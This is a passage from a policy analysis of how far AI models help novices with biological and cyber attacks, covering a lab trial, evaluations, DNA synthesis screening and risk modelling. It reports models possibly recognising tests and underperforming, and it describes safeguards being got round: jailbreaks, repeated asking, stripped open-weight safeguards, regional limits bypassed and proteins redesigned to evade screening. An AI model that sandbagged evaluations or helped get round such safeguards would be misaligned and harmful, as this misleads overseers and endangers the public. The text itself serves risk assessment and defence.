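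The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests people did not know how to use them well or when to trust them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These results are good evidence that chatbots help beginners answer biology questions, but people who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do the work.

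### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best public test of that next step is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

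For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them how to do the work. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Two other tasks involved measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material.

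Four people with models completed the main sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the models provided no visible uplift on this measure.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them.

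Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 20% chance of completing a task with the internet alone, the central estimate would raise that to about 28%. The interval would run from about 15%, meaning the chatbot made success less likely, to about 52%. The researchers estimated a probability of about 86% that chatbots help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

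#### How much can nine people show?

The main comparison depends on only nine people who finished. If two more participants with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than that of the group without models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

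The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. If models doubled a novice's odds of finishing, nine or ten of the 77 people with models would succeed on average, instead of about five. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting this effect, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

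A larger trial could do better. If *p* is the success rate without models and *q* the rate with them, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With *p* = 6.6% and *q* = 12.3%, which is what doubled odds would mean, this gives about 440 people per group. The actual trial had about 76. Anyone who cites it as proof that chatbots provide no uplift is claiming more than it could have shown.

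The trial is evidence against the most alarming claims about the models of mid-2025. If those models could reliably have guided beginners through the whole sequence, dozens of participants would have finished it. A real attack would also be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks and would have a stronger motive to learn how to use the models.

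### Newer models

On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the trial participants' questions and the models' answers. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 do better on the same kinds of questions.

Some participants in the trial failed because they followed bad advice, and newer models can remove that obstacle. This matters because a common explanation for the trial's result was a lack of **tacit knowledge**, the skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from written instructions. If that were the only obstacle, better advice would make little difference. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models, so it is unclear how many more of them would finish.

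*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, so the skills may be learnable individually but still difficult to combine.

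Other tests show rapid improvement with some persistent weaknesses. Successive models have scored higher on SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because they refuse more of the questions. One of the best-known tests asks about problems in virology laboratories. The leading model scored 43.8% on it, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. These scores, like the 4.16-fold result, are based on answers on a screen, so they can't replace a trial with people.

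Models are worse at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. Gamow Labs, which made the test, based the criteria on what the real laboratory did, so a model might lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Given a one-sentence hint, models often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could supply such hints but a novice usually couldn't, which is another reason to think that people with some training gain more from these models than complete beginners do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which uses 100 routine tasks, reports progress since GPT-5.6 Sol but continued failures in reading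 experimental data.

#### Developers' own judgements

Anthropic sorts the help a model could give with chemical and biological weapons into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

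Anthropic's assessment doesn't contradict the trial, which used older models and tested beginners. An organised group with trained scientists could act on advice that most of those participants could not use. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has reasons both to appear careful and to keep selling the model. It also assessed the model's capability rather than the risk.

#### Do the safeguards hold?

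The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported in July 2026 that it could get many leading models to give dangerous biological answers they should have refused. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) is evidence about weak safeguards but not about uplift, because it tests models rather than people. It is also unclear whether the researchers physically made some of the models' designs, which is the paper's strongest claim. The abstract says they did, but the introduction says they did not, for safety reasons.

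RAND's own tests of open-weight models raise a similar worry. Guerra's team found that these models were about as capable in biology as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. An attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses may therefore be able to use an open-weight model instead.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models, including limits on access from certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), these users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Anthropic's report shows that people can bypass the safeguards, but it is weak evidence that terrorists are trying to.

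### Do quiet years show that the fear is overblown?

Kratsios is among those who point out that people have warned about AI and biological weapons for years without an attack. This is evidence, but less than it seems. If the chance of an attack each year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the yearly chance were 5%, four quiet years in a row would still happen 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 2%, they would happen 92% of the time.

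| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 10% |
| 2% | 92% | 18% |
| 5% | 81% | 40% |
| 20% | 41% | 89% |
| 50% | 6% | 99.9% |

Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance is either 2% or 5%, and at first considers the two equally likely. The probability of four quiet years in a row is about 92% if the yearly chance is 2%, and about 81% if it is 5%. After four such years, the official should therefore put the probability of the lower figure at 92 / (92 + 81), or about 53%. The estimate has barely changed, though the choice between 2% and 5% makes a large difference to what the government should spend. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would take 59 years for the probability of an unbroken quiet run to fall below 1 in 20.

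The formula also holds the risk constant, but better models may raise it, and the models that worry experts most have been available for only a few months.

Years without an attack are evidence against extreme predictions. Someone who thought in 2022 that an attack had a 50% chance of happening each year should now be much less confident. But governments rarely need a risk that high to justify action. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people means an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year (the probability and death toll are invented for illustration).

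Officials could learn more from records of plots, failed attempts and suspicious orders than from the absence of attacks. If many people were attempting attacks and failing, the risk would depend on how long they kept failing. Better AI models would matter less if hardly anyone was trying.

### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics have stronger arguments than the number of years without an attack. One is that several early alarms weakened once researchers ran controlled tests. The 2024 studies found little of the uplift that the classroom exercise seemed to show. In 2025, Anthropic's internal trials found that Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial, where the group with AI did no better on the main test. Experts and forecasters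 had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the observed rate was lower with AI. They also overestimated how many people would succeed without it.

Biological terrorism is also rare. According to Hindustan Times, the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning postal buildings cost over $200 million. Bombs and guns have killed far more people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It later used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Biological attacks may be rare partly for lack of motive, since a contagious disease could kill the attacker's own supporters and can't be aimed at a particular enemy.

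The work also involves practical difficulties that no chatbot has yet removed. Experiments fail for unclear reasons, materials go bad, and an attacker working in secret can't ask colleagues for help. A design that looks promising on a computer may do nothing in a living cell. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated biological designs may not be viable and may therefore pose no risk.

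The argument from motive is the most durable, because a better model doesn't necessarily make more people want to start an epidemic. The argument from difficulty is likely to weaken as models give more accurate advice and laboratories automate more of the work. In an OpenAI experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures to find a cheaper way to make a protein, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

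Past terrorism is also a poor guide to the largest possible harm. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the 2001 attacks harmed only people who came into contact with the powder. A contagious pathogen could spread far beyond the people first exposed. Biological attacks could therefore remain very rare and still account for a large share of the expected harm from AI misuse.

### Screening orders for DNA

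Because a biological attack needs physical materials, governments can reduce the risk without changing any AI model. The measure with the widest support is **synthesis screening**. Laboratories often order custom DNA or RNA from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and a real organism.

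Screening works the same way whether an attacker got a design from Claude, a Chinese open-weight model or a library. It also costs AI companies very little, which may help explain why they support it. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, whose industry would be regulated, also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

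#### The American rules

The federal government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then made screening a condition of federal research funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement within 90 days. The White House published one on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after the deadline.

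Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must check almost every order with software that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

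NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker, which should be more informative than relying on the suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

#### Who can still avoid screening?

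The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both covered and exempt customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to exempt buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that do screen have to compete with cheaper ones that don't. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Bipartisan bills exist in both chambers, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. Until one does, a later president can rewrite the policy.

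Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an analysis for the United Kingdom estimating that each £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits. This estimate depends on an assumed probability of attack, which nobody knows well, so the exact ratio matters less than the modest cost of screening.

American law also can't reach every supplier. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. It suggests putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks on AI. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have also been working on screening.

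#### How good does screening have to be?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders, each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker doesn't know which suppliers screen. A single dangerous order then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being stopped. If the attacker tries three suppliers, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.72³) that at least one order gets through and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.28³) that at least one is caught. Screening can therefore stop an attack even when some of the material gets through, if the supplier that catches an order reports it and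 the police act quickly.

For this reason, the reporting rule may be as valuable as the refusals, and Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who could identify a supplier that never screens would need only one order, and the 98% would fall to zero.

The calculation also assumes that suppliers make different mistakes, but they might not. An October 2025 study in *Science* showed that AI tools could redesign some dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them in computer tests. Nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would have been harmful, and screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. But a weakness in widely used software could let the same order through at many suppliers at once. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*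 argues that screening against fixed lists is uneven and proposes a standard system that uses AI to recognise threats. It also recommends that CAISI test biological design tools.

The two main federal biosecurity policies of 2026 place no clear duties on the developers of those tools. The screening policy regulates suppliers and their customers. A White House policy on high-risk research, published in July, covers laboratory work that would make a pathogen more dangerous, including work that began with a computer design. It prohibits purely computational research only if a country or other entity of concern is involved. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the July policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting such risks, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring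 AI dangers* (2026).

### Finding and containing an outbreak

Since an attacker might get past every check, RAND recommends defenses at every stage, from safeguards in models and screening of materials to early detection of misuse and a rapid response. The response includes identifying who was responsible, which could deter some attackers.

Pathogen surveillance involves testing sources such as waste water or hospital samples to find a disease before doctors recognise an outbreak. Finding an outbreak early matters because contagious diseases can spread exponentially. If the number of cases doubles every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means the response starts with one-eighth as many cases. Stockpiles of masks, protective equipment and medicines let the response begin while scientists develop tests or vaccines for the new disease.

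These measures also protect people from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if AI never helps a terrorist. Some of them may also benefit from AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnosis, medical countermeasures and better ways to trace the source of an attack. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

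### Why early assessment matters more in biology

Biological defences usually take much longer to build than software patches. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but still took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. Factories, laboratories and trained staff can take years to build up. Even the new screening policy, which relies on existing software, will take 29 months from Trump's order in May 2025 to full effect in October 2027. In the first 18 of those months, the best models advanced from those in the laboratory trial to GPT-6 Astra.

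The calculation is similar to the one for a software flaw. People are exposed for roughly

months to build the defence − months of warning.

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, and officials start only when testers find that Alder's new model, Heron, would give novices dangerous help. Alder's safeguards prevent misuse, but an open-weight model with the same abilities appears six months later. The public is exposed for 24 − 6 = 18 months. If officials had foreseen the danger and started a year earlier, the exposure would have been six months. Thirty days of pre-launch testing would hardly change either figure.

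A government therefore needs a forecast of what models will be able to do in two or three years, as well as a test of each model before its release. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 provides neither for biology. SecureBio proposes regular, standardised tests by independent evaluators, whose results officials could compare across models. These results would help with forecasting, but the tests would still have to include trials with people to show how higher scores affect what someone can do in a laboratory.

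Officials would have to act while such forecasts were still uncertain, and some measures would do more harm than others if the forecasts proved wrong. If the danger turns out to be small, expanded surveillance and screening will have cost some money and slowed down a few orders, but barring biologists from the best models could delay treatments for people who are already ill. This is a reason to start early on the defences that take longest to build, and to require stronger evidence before restricting legitimate research.

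## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

An official choosing between restricting an AI model and paying for better defences needs an estimate of harm, but a test of the model produces only a score.

### From a threat model to a yearly figure

Suppose officials want to know how much Alder's model Heron would add to the danger of criminals shutting down hospital computers. They start with a threat model, a description of who would cause the harm, how, and which steps they would find hard. In this case, the attacker might be a small gang with ordinary hacking skills that breaks in through a known flaw and demands a ransom. The threat model determines which tests are relevant, so Heron's ability to invent new kinds of attack would matter little here because the gang uses a known flaw.

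Testers then measure how well Heron performs the steps the gang finds hard, and how much it improves on the gang's existing tools. They estimate who has access to the model and how often its safeguards would stop users like the gang. They also estimate the harm a successful attack would cause, in money, injuries or deaths.

The expected added harm per year is then roughly

number of actors × yearly chance that each tries × (chance of success with AI − chance without) × harm per success.

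The chance of success with AI has to allow for safeguards and limits on access. If an actor has a chance *b* of getting Heron's full help, and otherwise does no better than before, the difference in brackets becomes

*b* × (chance with full help − chance without).

Safeguards that stop half of all gangs therefore halve the added harm.

This formula assumes that Heron changes only the chance of success. Heron might also lead more people to attempt attacks, let each gang attack more hospitals, or make each attack more damaging. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. When AI changes several factors, officials should calculate the expected harm with and without the AI and subtract the second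 figure from the first.

They will rarely know any of these factors exactly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts to estimate each factor and say how uncertain they are. A computer then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a range of possible totals. The range is often very wide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that it is hard to be confident in an exact total without being very confident in every part of it.

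### How small gains multiply

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the uplift. Suppose 100 people might carry out an attack and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, so there is one attempt a year on average. An attack requires five independent steps, each with a 40% chance of success, and causes $1 billion in damage if all five succeed. An attempt therefore succeeds 0.4⁵ = 1.0% of the time, so the expected loss is about $10 million a year.

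For the uplift, take the estimate from the laboratory trial that mid-2025 chatbots made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If Heron helped that much at every step, the results would be:

| Uplift at each step | Chance per step | Chance of the whole attack | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.0% | $0 |
| 0.74 | 29.6% | 0.2% | −$8 million |
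| 1.4 | 56% | 5.5% | $45 million |
| 2.62 | 104.8% (impossible) | — | — |

A fairly modest gain at each step makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. But the interval is so wide that it barely narrows the estimate. At the lower end, Heron's advice is bad enough to make the attack less likely to succeed, which prevents some harm. At the upper end, the probability of success at each step exceeds 100%. If the official caps every step at 100%, the attack always succeeds and the added loss is about $990 million a year.

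A ratio measured on one task can give an impossible result when applied to another. Someone who already succeeds at the second task 40% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as likely to succeed, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

#### If the steps are not independent

People who are good at one step are often good at the next, and this correlation can make the relative uplift smaller but the added harm larger. In an extreme case, 40% of attackers can complete all five steps and the rest can't complete any. Each step still has an average success rate of 40%, but the whole attack succeeds 40% of the time instead of 1%. If Heron raises the share of capable attackers to 56%, success becomes only 1.4 times as likely, but the increase is 16 percentage points instead of 4.5, so the added loss is $160 million a year.

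The trial allows a rough check on this. If a gain of 1.42 (the unrounded figure) had multiplied across the three core tasks, novices with chatbots would have been almost 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 times, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The difference may be partly because some participants were better at everything, which their statistical model allows for. The 1.42 is also an estimate for a typical task, not for these three in particular.

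*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that officials can still multiply the probabilities of the steps if each is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier steps will complete the next. These probabilities are hard to measure because few people in a trial may reach the later steps.

AI may help with only some of the steps. If Heron makes success at three steps the same 1.4 times as likely, while the other two depend on equipment, the overall chance of success rises from 1.0% to 2.8%. Even perfect advice on those three steps would raise it only to 16%. This is why some people think physical obstacles limit the biological risk.

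That reasoning is weaker if attackers can get round an obstacle in several ways. If two independent routes each work 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of completing the step. An assessor who considers only the obvious route will underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues think that some physical stages of a biological attack can be completed in more than one way, and that laboratory automation is gradually weakening other obstacles.

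### Two published estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual or a group of up to five deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He considers how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make the virus, how many would try in a given year, and how many the authorities would stop. He then estimates how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would die.

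Righetti supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps them plan an attack. He also assumes that these graduates would be twice as likely to try. Without new protective measures, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

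Righetti's 1.0% estimate with AI has a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%, so the lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his report and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They largely agreed with him, but their agreement is only partly independent support because they were reviewing his work.

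His estimate is conditional on a test result that nobody has obtained, though the laboratory trial doesn't quite rule out an effect that large. At the upper end of the trial's uncertainty, about 17% of people with chatbots would have finished, almost 11 percentage points more than the 6.6% without them. Even that result would not show that a novice could make a dangerous virus, because the trial used a harmless one.

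In a similar calculation for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year. They start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The estimate of added harm scales with the starting figure used.

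The researchers also chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves, and they present the $68 billion result as an illustration. It doesn't subtract any harm that the model would help defenders prevent. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which they think AI defences are most mature. If those defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

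### More harm than what?

The **marginal risk** of a model is the harm its release adds to what would have happened anyway, so it depends on what the model is compared with. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI sets its threshold for biological help relative to the tools people had in 2021, while Google DeepMind sets its cyber threshold relative to a world without generative AI. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it compared Fable with other models already on the market. The same model could look dangerous by the first two standards and harmless by Anthropic's.

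Comparing each model only with its rivals can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model's marginal risk is small, but together the models have added five percentage points.

Governments need both kinds of comparison. An official deciding whether to restrict Heron should ask what attackers could do with the next best model, because withholding Heron achieves little if they can switch to that model. The official should count everything AI has added to attackers' abilities when deciding how much to spend on defences.

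Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that in biology it is hard to set a credible baseline even for risk without AI, because of variable data and the role of hands-on skill.

### How tests mislead

Testers underestimate a model if they put less effort into drawing out its abilities than an attacker would. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, models did up to 59% better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with a small budget may therefore still succeed with a larger one.

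Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of CyberGym, a hacking test, using OpenAI's own set-up. The best result Anterola and colleagues cite for all 1,507 tasks is about 20%.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it performs below its ability, or refuses dangerous requests more strictly than it would in normal use, the risk estimate will be too low. Such changes are hard to detect. In Anthropic's trials of help with biology, participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial, but the samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the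 rise and the dip could be due to chance.

Some tests are now too easy for the best models. The top score on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, is about 93%, which leaves little room to show that a new model is better. An assessor who relies on it will underestimate the new model's advance. Assessors can also overestimate what a model can do. Models have nearly reached the maximum score on some written questions about biological threats, but these mostly test the planning stage, so full marks would not show that a model has mastered a whole attack.

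Small trials often find no statistically significant effect, and officials who read that as no effect will underestimate the risk. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt, since a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Small trials that do find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference is likely to pass the statistical test.

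Test conditions can bias an estimate in either direction. A simulated network without human defenders or a biology exam without laboratory work makes attacks look too easy. A trial that gives novices only eight weeks may make an attack look too hard. Assessors also borrow figures from one kind of attack to estimate another. For example, Anterola and colleagues applied success rates for ransomware to the takeover of a whole network. Varying the two most doubtful steps moved their estimate for the whole attack between about 5% and 12%.

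An assessor can list each likely error, note whether it raises or lowers the estimate, and calculate how much the estimate would change without it. This is better than adding one large safety margin, because some of these errors already make the estimate too high.

### Open-weight models

Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, officials should assess such a model as if it had none. In the formula, *b* is 1 for anyone who can afford to run the model, even if the model refused every dangerous request in testing. Attackers can also train the model further and connect it to better tools, so testers should try both.

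The safeguards of recent open-weight models did little to stop UK AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks but complied when the testers asked a few more times. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did not refuse to help with offensive cyber work in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

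AISI warns that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also tested them before any had matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The estimate applies only to cyber, so officials can't use it to predict when an open-weight model will reach a given level in biology.

This gap also matters for closed models, because their safeguards may only delay criminals until an equivalent open-weight model is released. A yearly risk estimate for Heron should include the probable date of that release. After that date, restricting Heron will prevent much less harm, even though the total danger will be higher.

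Limiting a closed model to selected users can also be less protective than it looks. Anterola and colleagues calculated, using illustrative numbers, that such a programme would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Auditors checking whether a real programme achieves this would need to know how often it accepts false identities, criminals steal accounts, and users get round the filters.

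### Stating probability and confidence separately

An estimate of 5% can come from thousands of recorded incidents or from three experts' guesses. New evidence could change the experts' figure more easily, so officials need to know how good the evidence is as well as how likely the harm is.

US intelligence agencies have rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive's seven-point probability scale gives each verbal expression a range:

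| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is a separate matter. Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, it can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well analysts understand the topic. Analysts should explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, which developments would change that. An assessment of Heron could follow the same pattern (with invented numbers):

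> We estimate a 6% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage in the year after Heron's release, compared with 4% if Alder does not release it. We have low confidence in these figures because Heron has not been tested against a professional security team and we know little about how many groups would use it. If it evaded such a team, we would raise the 6% estimate to about 10%.

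The low confidence in this statement means that the real figures could be well above or below the estimates, not that the risk is low. Testing Heron against a security team would therefore be worth the money.

According to the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define levels of confidence, so agencies have used the term inconsistently. An AI assessment should include a sentence defining "low" confidence.

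The verbal scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Righetti's two central estimates are 0.15% a year, which is below the scale's lowest band, and 1.0% a year, which is at the bottom of that band. An official who heard "almost no chance" both times would miss a nearly sevenfold increase. Over ten years, the same yearly chances would add up to about 1.5% and 10%, which the scale does distinguish. For biological attacks, it is better to give the numbers and the period they cover.

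### Checking forecasts afterwards

Once the outcome is known, officials can score a forecast. A common method, the Brier score, is

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one analyst gave an event an 80% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened, they score 0.04 and 0.16. If it did not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36. A single score may be luck, but an average over many forecasts shows whose probabilities deserve more weight.

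A forecasting question has to be precise enough for people to tell later whether the event happened. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007. Whether those bombings count depends on whether the question covered any use of a toxic chemical or only an attack that killed large numbers of people.

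Forecasts of cyberattacks are easier to score than forecasts of biological attacks. Officials can compare cyberattack forecasts with records of break-ins, ransom payments and losses. Anterola and colleagues note that there are no comparable records of sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can test a full risk estimate against experience. After a year without an attack, forecasts of 0.15% and 1.0% would have almost identical scores.

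Analysts can still forecast events that happen sooner and more often, such as how many novices will finish the next laboratory trial or when an open-weight model will first complete The Last Ones. The experts who overestimated success rates in the 2025 trial have already seen their forecasts proved wrong. A good record on such forecasts is some evidence of judgement, though it doesn't prove that the same person can estimate the chance of an epidemic.

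*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a way to check individual links in the chain after a model's release. Before release, a developer would set out its case that the model is safe enough as a series of specific claims. If it then discovered an event that weakened one of those claims, it would have to report the event within 24 hours. For example, Alder might claim that people without cybersecurity training can't use Heron to break into a realistic network. If an untrained student did so in a supervised exercise, Alder would have to report it even though nobody was harmed. Officials could then revise their estimate of Heron's uplift before a criminal tried the same thing.

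## What would a government need to assess these risks itself?

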